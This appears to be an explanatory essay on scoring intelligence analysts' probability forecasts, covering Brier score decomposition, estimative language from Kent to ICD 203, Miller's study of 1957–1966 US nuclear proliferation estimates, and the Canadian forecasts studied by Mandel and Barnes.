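# How accurate are intelligence analysts' forecasts, and what do the results mean for forecasting AI?

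## How a probability forecast is scored, and why intelligence agencies seldom did it

Intelligence analysts write reports for their governments on matters that other states hide or have not yet decided, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon or whether a ceasefire will hold. The evidence rarely settles such questions, so much of what analysts write is uncertain judgment. Presidents and generals act on these judgments, but for most of their history intelligence agencies did not track how often their analysts were right.

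Researchers have since filled part of the gap. Some compared the forecasts in old intelligence reports with what happened. From 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran large tournaments in forecasting world politics. The researchers disagree even on whether analysts are too sure of themselves or not sure enough. Their work also bears on newer forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will progress and what harm it may do, because the same scoring method applies.

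### One forecast proves little

Suppose an analyst gives a coup a 70 percent chance and no coup happens. This doesn't show whether the analyst judged badly, since events with a true 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser illustrate this with a deck of cards in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (2014). A person who thinks the top card of a shuffled deck is unlikely to be an ace is right, even when it turns out to be one. They recommend judging many forecasts together, just as a poker player with a poor sense of the odds wins some hands but loses over time.

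It takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose that events a forecaster calls 70 percent likely do happen 70 percent of the time. Out of ten such forecasts, there is about a 15 percent chance that five or fewer will come true, so a poor result on ten forecasts means little. Out of a hundred, the chance that fifty or fewer will come true is less than one in ten thousand. These figures assume that the events are unrelated. Ten forecasts about the same war are closer to one test than to ten.

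With a large set of forecasts, a researcher can measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. If it rains every tenth day and a meteorologist announces a 10 percent chance of rain every morning, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling rainy days from dry ones. The meteorologist has only repeated the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen.

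### The Brier score and its parts

The usual yardstick is the Brier score. Write the forecast f as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared gap between them, averaged over all N forecasts:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast gets (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.70)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25 on every question.

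Squaring the error rewards analysts for reporting what they believe. Suppose an analyst believes the probability of an event is p and reports q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p, so the analyst gets the best expected score by reporting p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Intelligence writers often prefer to talk about a "batting average", the share of calls that proved correct, which lacks this property. If the event happens, "almost certain" and "likely" both count as one hit, although "almost certain" was closer to the truth.

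An average also hides why a forecaster did well or badly, so researchers split it into parts. The version here is the one that Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied to Canadian intelligence reports:

Brier = VI − DI + CI

To compute the parts, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k holds Nₖ forecasts, each with the stated probability fₖ, and the event happened in a share ōₖ of them. The share of events that happened over the whole set, the base rate, is ō. Then:

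VI = ō(1 − ō)

DI = (1/N) × Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

CI = (1/N) × Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

VI, the outcome variance, measures how uncertain the events are. It equals the score of a forecaster who gives the base rate every time. DI, the discrimination index, is the credit for sorting events into groups that occur at different rates, so higher is better. CI, the calibration index, is the penalty for assigning the wrong probabilities to those groups, and it is zero for a perfect forecaster.

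For example, Ana, Ben and Cara forecast the same ten events. All three put the same five in a "high" group and the other five in a "low" group, and they differ only in the probabilities they assign. Four events in the high group happen, and one in the low group does.

| Forecaster | High and low forecasts | VI | DI | CI | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% and 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
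| Ben | 95% and 5% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |
| Cara | 60% and 40% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Five of the ten events happened, so the base rate is 0.5 and VI is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for everyone. The event happened 80 percent of the time in the high group and 20 percent in the low group. Each figure is 0.3 from the base rate, so DI is 0.3² = 0.09, also for everyone. Only CI differs. Ana's numbers match the frequencies, so her CI is 0. Ben's are 15 points too extreme, which gives a CI of 0.15² = 0.0225, and Cara's are 20 points too close to 50 percent, which gives 0.20² = 0.04.

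Ben is overconfident, meaning his probabilities are more extreme than his accuracy warrants. Cara is underconfident. Nearly all of Ben's score comes from two forecasts. He gave 95% to an event that didn't happen and 5% to one that did, and each of these scored 0.9025. Cara's penalty is small on every question.

Ben and Cara could both match Ana without learning anything new about the world. A reader who knows that Ben's 95 percent forecasts come true 80 percent of the time can read them as 80 percent. Researchers call this correction recalibration. It can't fix poor discrimination, because the forecaster would have to know which events belong in which group.

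Scores on different subjects are hard to compare because VI differs between them. The best possible forecaster scores 0.25 on coin tosses. If the question is whether the top card is an ace, the best forecaster says one in 13 every time and averages about 0.07. (Friedman and Zeckhauser print 0.077, which is the probability itself; the score is 1/13 × 12/13, or 0.071.) An analyst who covers a stable region will therefore get a better score than an equally skilled analyst who covers a volatile one. Mandel and Barnes partly correct for this by dividing DI by VI, which gives the share of the outcome variance that the forecasts explain. For Ana, Ben and Cara, that share is 36 percent.

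### Words in place of numbers

Scoring a forecast this way requires a numerical probability, and intelligence analysts have mostly used words. The problem was already clear in the early years of the CIA. In March 1951 its Board of National Estimates, which produced the government's most senior joint forecasts, wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board and later its chairman, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This surprised the State Department official, who, like his staff, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 in favor of an attack to 80 to 20.

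In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) describes this episode and the failed reform that followed. Kent and a colleague first tried to attach odds to 11 phrases, found the distinctions too fine for the evidence, and cut the list to five. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6. "Probable" meant 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7, each with its own margin. "Possible" was for important matters to which nobody could attach odds, and writers were never to modify it with words like "serious" or "distinct". The scheme was not fully consistent, because in a model note to readers Kent defined "unlikely", a synonym of "probably not", as a 25 percent chance.

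Colleagues whom Kent nicknamed the "poets" thought the project gave language a bogus precision, and Kent stopped pressing for an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same 1964 issue of the CIA's journal, reported a survey of how people in intelligence understood such terms. They broadly agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant but disagreed widely on the rest.

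The most famous misreading came before the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of CIA-trained Cuban exiles in April 1961. According to Wyden's 1979 history, cited by Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the Joint Chiefs privately put the odds of success at about 30 percent but wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had a "fair chance". General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable.

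The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no number in their memorandum of February 3, 1961. They judged the initial military prospects of an earlier plan, for a landing near the town of Trinidad, to be favorable, but warned that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Kennedy therefore had some grounds for optimism beyond the ambiguous word "fair", and the 30 percent figure comes from later recollection. The phrase "fair chance" makes the forecast impossible to grade. Given the failure, the Chiefs would score a respectable 0.09 if it meant 30 percent and 0.49 if it meant 70 percent.

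One agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is the Pentagon's intelligence service, did begin printing percentages beside judgments in some of its reports in January 1976. General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought analysts could give percentages, as weather forecasters did every day. Marchio (2014) reconstructed the episode from declassified files in *If the Weatherman Can*. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied were in favor. From July 1976 until at least August 1977, it put a percentage on every major judgment in one of its main report series.

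Then the practice faded. The officials who had pushed for it left, and when researchers interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence for an April 1977 study, they heard few complaints about the old vocabulary. Only 17 percent of those surveyed earlier had replied, and they were probably the enthusiasts. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the reports, told Marchio that the practice also faded because the agency never consistently tracked whether the judgments came true. The analysts had the numbers needed for scoring, but without scoring, neither they nor their readers could learn whether events given a 70 percent chance happened about that often.

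American agencies did eventually agree on a vocabulary. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, as National Intelligence University researchers recount, Congress required the agencies to evaluate how well their reports express uncertainty. The resulting rules are Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. In the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, ties each phrase to a range:

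| Phrase | Permitted alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which is how good they think their evidence is, and must not put both in one sentence. The ranges are an improvement on Kent's day, but they are wide. An analyst who thinks an event is 55 percent likely and one who thinks it is 80 percent likely both write "likely". If the event happens, their actual estimates would score 0.20 and 0.04. Analysts may not even follow the scale in practice. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief called it restrictive and cumbersome and thought analysts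 quite unlikely to consult it.

### The case against keeping score

Under the same directive, the agencies regularly review their reports for tradecraft, meaning sourcing, logic and the treatment of alternatives. ODNI does list accurate judgment among the tradecraft standards, but Friedman and Zeckhauser think this is confusing, because nobody can test whether good tradecraft produces accurate forecasts if accuracy is already part of the definition. They knew of no public program that scored the forecasts themselves. Thomas Fingar, the senior official for analysis from 2005 to 2008, wrote that "there is no mechanism to evaluate collective performance".

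One argument against scoring forecasts was that events are unique. Kristan Wheaton, an intelligence scholar, argued that calibration makes sense only for things that repeat, and that every intelligence question worth asking is one of a kind. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that scoring tests the analyst, who makes hundreds of forecasts, rather than any single event. They add that if the same questions did recur, agencies could work out the odds from past results and would hardly need analysts. This seems right, but analysts' scores are still hard to compare because the mix of hard and easy questions differs from desk to desk. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest comparing only analysts who work on similar subjects, or having outside raters judge in advance how predictable each question is.

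Proponents of scoring argue that reviewers can evaluate vaguely worded forecasts, and can do much of the work without numerical probabilities. A reviewer can collect the events that analysts called "likely" and those they called "unlikely", then compare how often each group happened. If the "unlikely" events happened just as often, the words carry no information. To calculate a Brier score, a reviewer can assign each phrase the middle of its probability range, or ask several readers what probability they infer from the text and average the answers, which gives what researchers call an imputed probability.

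Forecasts without clear deadlines are harder to deal with. If an analyst writes that a dictator will probably fall "soon" and he falls two years later, reasonable people will disagree about whether the forecast came true. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that they cannot tell what share of real forecasts have this problem. They argue that a forecast too vague to grade afterwards was probably of little use beforehand. That is a fair point about what policymakers need, but researchers must still drop such forecasts or guess how to score them, and either choice can shift the results.

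The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, also explained in 2007 that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction, and concluded that the analyst is "back to relying on gut feeling". These are objections to showing numbers to presidents. Analysts could leave the published text alone and privately log a number for scoring, as Friedman and Zeckhauser propose. With enough forecasts, anyone could also answer Lowenthal's question by checking whether events an analyst rated at 70% happened more often than those the same analyst rated at 60%. When Friedman and colleagues later tested this on IARPA's tournament data, rounding forecasts to the seven official phrases made them less accurate.

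Another objection was cost. Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, estimated in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean reviewing at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people grading one judgment a day each could more than keep up with that volume. Those four would have to work more than 310 days a year, so about five people would be needed, which is still a trivial expense for a government that spends tens of billions on intelligence.

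The main reason agencies seldom scored their forecasts was probably fear of what the scores might reveal. Mandel and Barnes list this fear as one reason, along with the shortage of numeric forecasts and the habit of not recording outcomes. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the fear is misplaced, because the existing system already judges analysts, and does it badly. Managers count how many reports a person produces. Congress holds hearings after a surprise such as the Arab uprisings of 2011, and an agency with no record of its ordinary forecasts cannot show how accurate it usually is.

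### What Tetlock led people to expect

Anyone wary of being scored could point to the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and had collected 82,361 forecasts from them by 2003. Some questions fell inside a person's specialty and some outside it. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes a typical question, in which the expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10 and Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives a lower total of 28,000 predictions, probably because it counts each set of three as one.

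The experts barely beat well-informed non-experts, if they beat them at all, and both groups did badly against simple statistical rules. When the choices were "better", "same" and "worse", the forecasters often scored worse than someone who gave each a one-third chance. The experts were also overconfident, more so than Ben. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events to which experts gave a 90 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time.

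Tetlock called experts who drew on many ideas foxes and those who saw the world through a single theory hedgehogs, a contrast he borrowed from the Greek poet Archilochus. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, though even they did worse than the simple rules. Collins reports that foxes also learned more when events contradicted their forecasts, shifting their beliefs by 59 percent of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs.

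The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought Tetlock had been unfair to the experts. On Econlib in 2007, he objected that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. Tetlock had deliberately left out "dumb questions" with obvious answers, which would have raised the experts' scores but not the chimp's. The objection also matters for intelligence forecasts. An intelligence report may contain plenty of forecasts that any specialist would find easy, while study designers tend to pick questions whose answers are in doubt, so the same person could score very well on one set and only moderately on the other.

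There were other reasons to doubt that analysts would resemble Tetlock's pundits. Mandel and Barnes point out that weather forecasters and expert bridge players are very well calibrated, and that forecasts are a core part of what an analyst produces. Patients who recover don't go back to check their physician's prognosis, but an analyst has little besides forecasts to show a client. However, Tetlock's best forecasters explained only about 20 percent of the variance in outcomes, which made the 76 percent that Mandel and Barnes found in the Canadian reports hard to believe at first.

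## American estimates of who would build nuclear weapons, 1957 to 1966

In 1957 and 1958, American intelligence agencies were about as bad at forecasting which countries would seek nuclear weapons as Tetlock's experts were at forecasting politics. From 1960 they were much better. The political scientist Nicholas Miller scored close to 200 of these forecasts in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) and concluded that the agencies had learned from their early failures. The improvement is large and hard to dismiss, but the evidence that learning caused it is weaker.

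The forecasts come from seven National Intelligence Estimates, the joint papers of Kent's Board of National Estimates. In spring 1957, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, the State Department asked the CIA which countries might be next. The first estimate came out that June. Others followed in 1958, 1960, 1961, 1963, 1964 and 1966, generally looking ten years ahead.

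The National Security Archive (2005), a research group that gets government records declassified, published the estimates with a commentary. In 1957 analysts thought it nearly certain that a growing number of countries would get nuclear weapons within the decade. They gave Japan an even chance of building them and thought Sweden was likely to. By 1963 they expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years.

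### Turning the estimates into scores

In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, recalled trying to calculate how often the estimates were right and finding it impossible. Many judgments depended on conditions that never came about, and a statement that something was "possible" could hardly turn out wrong. Most of the others were too easy to deserve credit. Miller avoided some of these problems by looking only at judgments about whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would come to seek them. Miller checked these against a 2004 dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way that codes which countries pursued nuclear weapons.

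A judgment counted as correct if the estimators put the odds above 50 percent and the event happened in the stated period, or if they put the odds below 50 percent and it did not. Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* lists 199 testable judgments and another 54, about a fifth of the total, that were too vague to score because the estimators had written "could", "might" or "possibly". (The yearly counts add up to 55, not 54.) The estimators presumably used such words most often when they knew least, so the scores may cover the easier four-fifths of their judgments.

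| Year of estimate | Testable judgments | Too vague to score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 6 | 39% |
| 1958 | 25 | 8 | 56% |
| 1960 | 36 | 10 | 92% |
| 1961 | 32 | 7 | 81% |
| 1963 | 27 | 9 | 85% |
| 1964 and 1966 | 61 | 15 | 87% |

The last figure follows from the totals for the whole period. Over all seven estimates, 78 percent of the testable judgments were correct.

### Too many predicted bombs

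Most of the early errors were forecasts that a country would seek the bomb when it did not. In 1957 and 1958 the analysts predicted 32 times that a country would seek the bomb, and were wrong 18 times. They predicted 11 times that a country would hold back, and were wrong 4 times. That made them right 21 times out of 43, while always predicting that no new country would try for a bomb would have been right 25 times. In the later estimates the analysts were right 135 times out of 156, and the same constant prediction would have been right 100 times.

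In 1957 and 1958, judgments at 75 percent came true 35 percent of the time (6 of 17), and judgments stated as certain came true 43 percent of the time (6 of 14). From 1960 to 1966, the figures were 76 percent (25 of 33) and 94 percent (29 of 31). The Brier score calculated from these calibration tables, where lower is better, fell from 0.38 to 0.12. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Recalibration would not have fixed the forecasts in the first two papers, because the "certain" judgments came true hardly more often than the 75 percent ones.

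The near-perfect match at 75 percent in the 1960s is somewhat suspect because the estimators mostly used words, which had to be translated into percentages. Kent took "probable" to mean 75 percent, but Smith, who worked beside him for years, took it to mean 60 or 65 percent. Using Smith's figure would make the 1960s analysts slightly underconfident, though the earlier ones would still be badly overconfident.

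There were probably so many false positives because the analysts knew more about reactors and uranium than about what foreign governments wanted. The 1957 paper counted up to ten countries with the potential to make a few weapons. The ability did spread, and by 1963 the estimators thought a program making two bombs a year would cost at most $180 million, but few of the countries that could afford one went ahead. The later papers distinguished more clearly between ability and intent. The State Department's text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) defines the task as judging both "capabilities and intentions" over the next decade, and the estimators separated countries that had decided to build weapons, such as France and Israel, from the larger group that could build them.

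These estimates looked about ten years ahead at a dangerous technology and had to separate what a country could do from what it would choose to do. Intelligence forecasts seldom combine these tasks, but forecasts of AI often do. The Swedish military wanted nuclear weapons for years and ran secret research on them, so the forecast of a Swedish bomb came closer to being right than a yes-or-no score can show.

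From 1960 to 1966 the errors leaned slightly the other way, with 13 wrong predictions that a country would hold back and 8 that it would go ahead. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, one of the worst misses came just after China's first nuclear test, when the estimators failed to predict Israel's bomb. A percentage of correct predictions counts that miss the same as a mistake about Belgium.

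Miller checked whether the improvement depended on the scoring. With a different dataset of who pursued the bomb, by Philipp Bleek, the share correct still rises from 49 to 83 percent. Counting only the judgments about outcomes, and dropping those about process, it rises from 55 to 91 percent. A similar estimate from 1974 got 89 percent right, so the gain seems to have lasted. (Estimates from 1982 and 1985 used a five-year window, and Miller left them out as not comparable.)

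Censorship is harder to check for. The CIA cut every reference to Israel from the copy of the 1960 estimate that it released to the National Security Archive. The Black Vault's *Cold War Nuclear Assessment Re-Released with Fewer Redactions After Five-Year Review* describes a fuller version of the 1963 paper, released in 2026, after Miller's study. If the missing passages are mostly about Israel, where the estimates got worse after 1958, the 1960s estimates may have been slightly less accurate than the available record suggests.

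### Learning without knowing the answers

The agencies reviewed estimates in two ways. Soon after finishing an estimate, the drafters wrote a post-mortem, which listed gaps in the evidence but did not assess whether the judgments were right. From 1955 they also wrote validity studies to check how an earlier estimate had held up, often when they were revising it. A 1957 study found that an estimate had been wrong to give somewhat better than even odds of a settlement in Algeria within a year. According to the study, the drafters had been too hopeful about French willingness to face the situation and had not foreseen the Suez intervention. The summaries of these studies gave verdicts in words, without percentages.

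The 1958 nuclear estimate received both a post-mortem and a validity study. The American embassy in Sweden sent comments on it in September 1958. The economics counselor thought the paper exaggerated Swedish potential, while the Army attaché broadly agreed with it. The covering memo objected to the "flat statement" that Sweden was likely to build a bomb unless disarmament made progress. In October the US Intelligence Board, which approved the estimates, issued the post-mortem. According to the National Security Archive, the board found the sources on French plans inadequate and wanted more reporting from embassies, the military and the CIA. The State Department sent the post-mortem to its embassies in December. In 1960 the CIA produced the validity study, which Miller cites in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*. The replacement estimate, the first accurate one, came out that September.

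That sequence fits Miller's explanation, but the analysts could not have learned from outcomes as a weather forecaster does. The 1958 forecasts mostly ran to 1968, so nobody reviewing them in 1960 could have known that Japan and Sweden would never build a bomb. The analysts could see that the evidence on intentions had been thin and that the expected programs had not started, which let them correct their reasoning but not score most of their forecasts. That may be the only kind of learning available with a ten-year horizon.

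The best evidence for learning is in Miller's appendix, which separates the countries identified as intelligence targets in 1958 from the rest. After 1958, judgments about the targets became about 70 percentage points more likely to be correct. For the other countries the gain was about 14 points, too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The Brier score for the targets fell from 0.52 to 0.065. Some rebound was likely after such a bad start, but a rebound alone would be unlikely to take the score so far below 0.23, which is what someone who knew only the base rate would have scored. Extra reporting on the targets could explain both the size of the gain and why it was concentrated in those countries.

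Miller also compared the reasoning in the 1960s papers with what historians later found about West Germany and Japan, and judged that the analysts were mostly right for the right reasons. They expected worries about American protection to push West Germany toward nuclear weapons, and domestic politics and fear of the Soviet response to hold it back. They gave too much weight to treaties in the German case and to public opposition in the Japanese one.

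### Other things that changed

Accuracy jumped in September 1960, when Eisenhower was still in office. That timing counts against three later developments as causes. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, a January 1961 post-mortem on the late discovery of Israel's program called for much more attention to the subject, and a 1963 treaty banned most nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came after the last estimate in the sample.

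Accuracy may have improved because new staff were better than the people they replaced. Of the 13 members of the Board of National Estimates in 1958, 8 had served in 1957. The figure was the same in 1960, so the largest jump in accuracy came without any net change in the number of 1957 members on the board. There is no similar record for the junior analysts who did most of the work, and they may have mattered more.

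Satellite photographs probably do not explain why the estimates improved. Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, began in 1959, but it photographed nuclear sites in places like China, India and Israel, and the estimates improved most for European allies and Japan. Analysts also cannot easily infer a government's intentions from photographs, since a reactor can serve a civilian or a military program.

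The share of judgments too vague to score fell from about 25 percent in 1957 and 1958 to about 21 percent afterwards, so the analysts did not raise their scores by hedging more. Giving fewer specific dates could also have raised their scores, because judgments with a time frame shorter than ten years were wrong much more often. Adjusting for this reduces the improvement from about 40 percentage points to 35.

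When Miller compared each country with itself, judgments from 1960 on were 43 percentage points more likely to be correct than earlier ones. Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany each drew at least two false positives in the 1950s and much better forecasts afterwards. So the improvement didn't come only from analysts moving on to easier countries, though the sample does contain some very easy ones, such as six Soviet allies in Eastern Europe, on which all 11 judgments were correct.

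These checks rule out the simplest alternative explanations, but a country can change between one forecast and the next. Swedish opinion was turning against nuclear weapons in these years, and a government's intentions may get easier to read as it makes up its mind. American policy was changing too. Smith worried about forecasts that fail because Washington acts on them. In 1957 the estimators thought the United States could keep West Germany from building a bomb by giving it access to American weapons in wartime. If warnings like theirs led to policies that stopped allies from building nuclear weapons, some of the false positives were useful, and part of the later accuracy came from forecasting countries that Washington was already restraining. The scores cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of better analysis.

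The sample is also smaller than the number of judgments suggests. Only two papers came before the change and five after it, and the judgments in a paper share drafters and assumptions. One mistaken belief, for example that countries able to build a bomb usually will, could have caused most of the early errors. Once the drafters dropped it, they could be right about Japan in 1960 and be counted right again for repeating that view in every later paper. It seems well supported that the agencies learned something between July 1958 and September 1960, but the idea that the validity study taught them is a guess. The added reporting is at least as likely a cause.

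A better test of whether the validity studies improved accuracy would be to score estimates on an unrelated subject from the same years. The agencies wrote these studies on most of their estimates between 1955 and 1962, so if the studies caused the improvement, accuracy should have risen on other subjects too. The general lessons the agencies drew would not obviously have helped with nuclear weapons. A long review of the estimates on the Soviet Union traced the worst political errors to a reluctance to predict change, whereas the early nuclear forecasters had predicted too much.

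The agencies dropped regular validity studies around the end of 1962. Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed that it had not done them more convincingly, and relieved when they petered out. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* counts the studies and post-mortems among efforts that were "limited and intermittent".

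## Canadian strategic intelligence forecasts, 2005 to 2011 and after

Some forty years after the American agencies let their validity studies lapse, Alan Barnes began checking numerical forecasts against events at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where he ran the Middle East and Africa division. The secretariat writes strategic assessments for the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, and for other senior officials. Following Kent, Barnes gave his analysts a set of phrases, each with a number out of ten. "Very unlikely" meant 1 and "almost certain" meant 9. The analysts included the numbers in internal versions of their reports but not in the versions sent to readers.

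In a 2014 article for the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options, David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, recalls that Barnes was already tracking outcomes when the two met. Mandel offered to do the statistics. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Barnes found some Canadian analysts reluctant to use numerical probabilities, partly because they thought these were hard to calculate and feared misleading their readers.

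### From 3,881 judgments to 1,514 scores

Mandel and Barnes took every judgment from reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011, then narrowed the set in four steps.

| Step | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Drop explanations of past or current events, and forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y" | 2,315 |
| Drop forecasts without a number | 1,943 |
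| Drop forecasts with an unclear outcome | 1,562 |
| Drop forecasts by teams, or with incomplete data | 1,514 |

The researchers counted a forecast only once if a report repeated it. Two subject experts from outside the division then decided whether each event had happened. One typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Another put the chance at 9 in 10 that distrust between a country and a certain group would keep them from forming a stronger alliance. That forecast had no deadline, so the researchers took one from the period the report covered.

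The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of the forecasts. If someone picked at random one event that happened and one that did not, there was a 94 percent chance that the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened. Statisticians call this figure the area under the ROC curve, and guessing would give 50 percent. The Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as follows:

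0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The outcomes had a variance of 0.240. The analysts' discrimination accounted for 0.182 of that, and imperfect calibration added 0.016 to their error. Their average forecast was within a percentage point of the base rate, so they did not predict too many events or too few. Senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones, with ROC areas of 0.951 and 0.909. But only seven of the 15 analysts were ever senior, and they wrote 68 percent of the forecasts, so a couple of talented people could account for the gap.

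The little calibration error there was came mostly from underconfidence. On average, the forecasts were about 7.6 percentage points too close to 50 percent. The typical gap was 4.4 points on questions that experts rated easier and 10.6 points on harder ones. It was also larger on questions that mattered more to policymakers (7.1 points) than on those that mattered less (4.4 points). Both patterns are unusual. People normally become overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The Policy Options article makes the analysts look better calibrated than they were. It gives the example that about 75 percent of the events they gave a 75 percent chance happened, but the correction that Mandel and Barnes fitted to the data suggests that the true figure was closer to 90 percent.

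### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

The correction uses a formula from earlier research on judgment. If f is the original forecast, the new forecast t is:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

The number a sets the strength of the correction. A value of 1 leaves forecasts unchanged, and values above 1 move them away from 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and got the best calibration at 2.2.

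The formula changes a forecast of 75 percent to about 92 percent. Raising 0.75 to the power 2.2 gives 0.531, raising 0.25 to the same power gives 0.047, and 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.047) is about 0.92. This is the same as raising the odds to the power 2.2, which changes 3 to 1 into about 11 to 1.

The analysts' scale did not include 92 percent, so Mandel and Barnes also rounded each result to the nearest value the analysts used.

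| Original forecast | After the formula | Nearest point on the unit's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula cut the average miscalibration from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, and the rounded version cut it to 4.6. (These are square roots of the calibration index, so they count large gaps more heavily than a plain average would.) The Brier score fell modestly, from 0.074 to about 0.060. The formula never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can lower the score only by improving calibration, not discrimination.

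There are good reasons not to apply this correction automatically. Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested the formula on the same forecasts, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. The rounded version also turns "almost certain" into "certain", which may lead a minister to stop preparing for the alternative. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction, which would have made the overconfident American nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958 much worse. They also warn that policymakers may already have learned to treat a cautious source's forecasts as more certain than stated, in which case the forecasts would be corrected twice.

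### Were the questions easy?

The main published criticism came from Tetlock himself and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who argued in *Judging political judgment* (2014) that the Canadian analysts' forecasts were too different from those of Tetlock's experts to compare. Tetlock's experts did worst on forecasts that often ran five years or more, while 59 percent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months and 96 percent less than a year. Over half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analyst gave 0 or 10 percent to something that didn't happen, or 90 or 100 percent to something that did. Since the average for all the Canadian forecasts was 0.074, the rest must have averaged about 0.14 or worse, which is still good but much less startling.

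Mandel and Barnes had experts rate how hard each question was, and the experts classed 55 percent as "harder". Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?" The experts also rated the questions after the events, when outcomes can seem to have been inevitable. Tetlock and Mellers would prefer ratings made in advance, though they admit this means asking raters to predict how unpredictable the world will be. A good score can also mislead. If two navies spend a year provoking each other and nobody dies, a forecast that gave a fatal clash a low probability gets an excellent score, even though one nervous officer could have changed the result.

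Mandel and Barnes point out that the analysts' underconfidence grew on the harder questions, when it should have shrunk if easy questions were its only cause. This is some evidence against that explanation, but if the raters could see that an analyst had hedged, they may have rated the question as harder for that reason, which would produce the same pattern.

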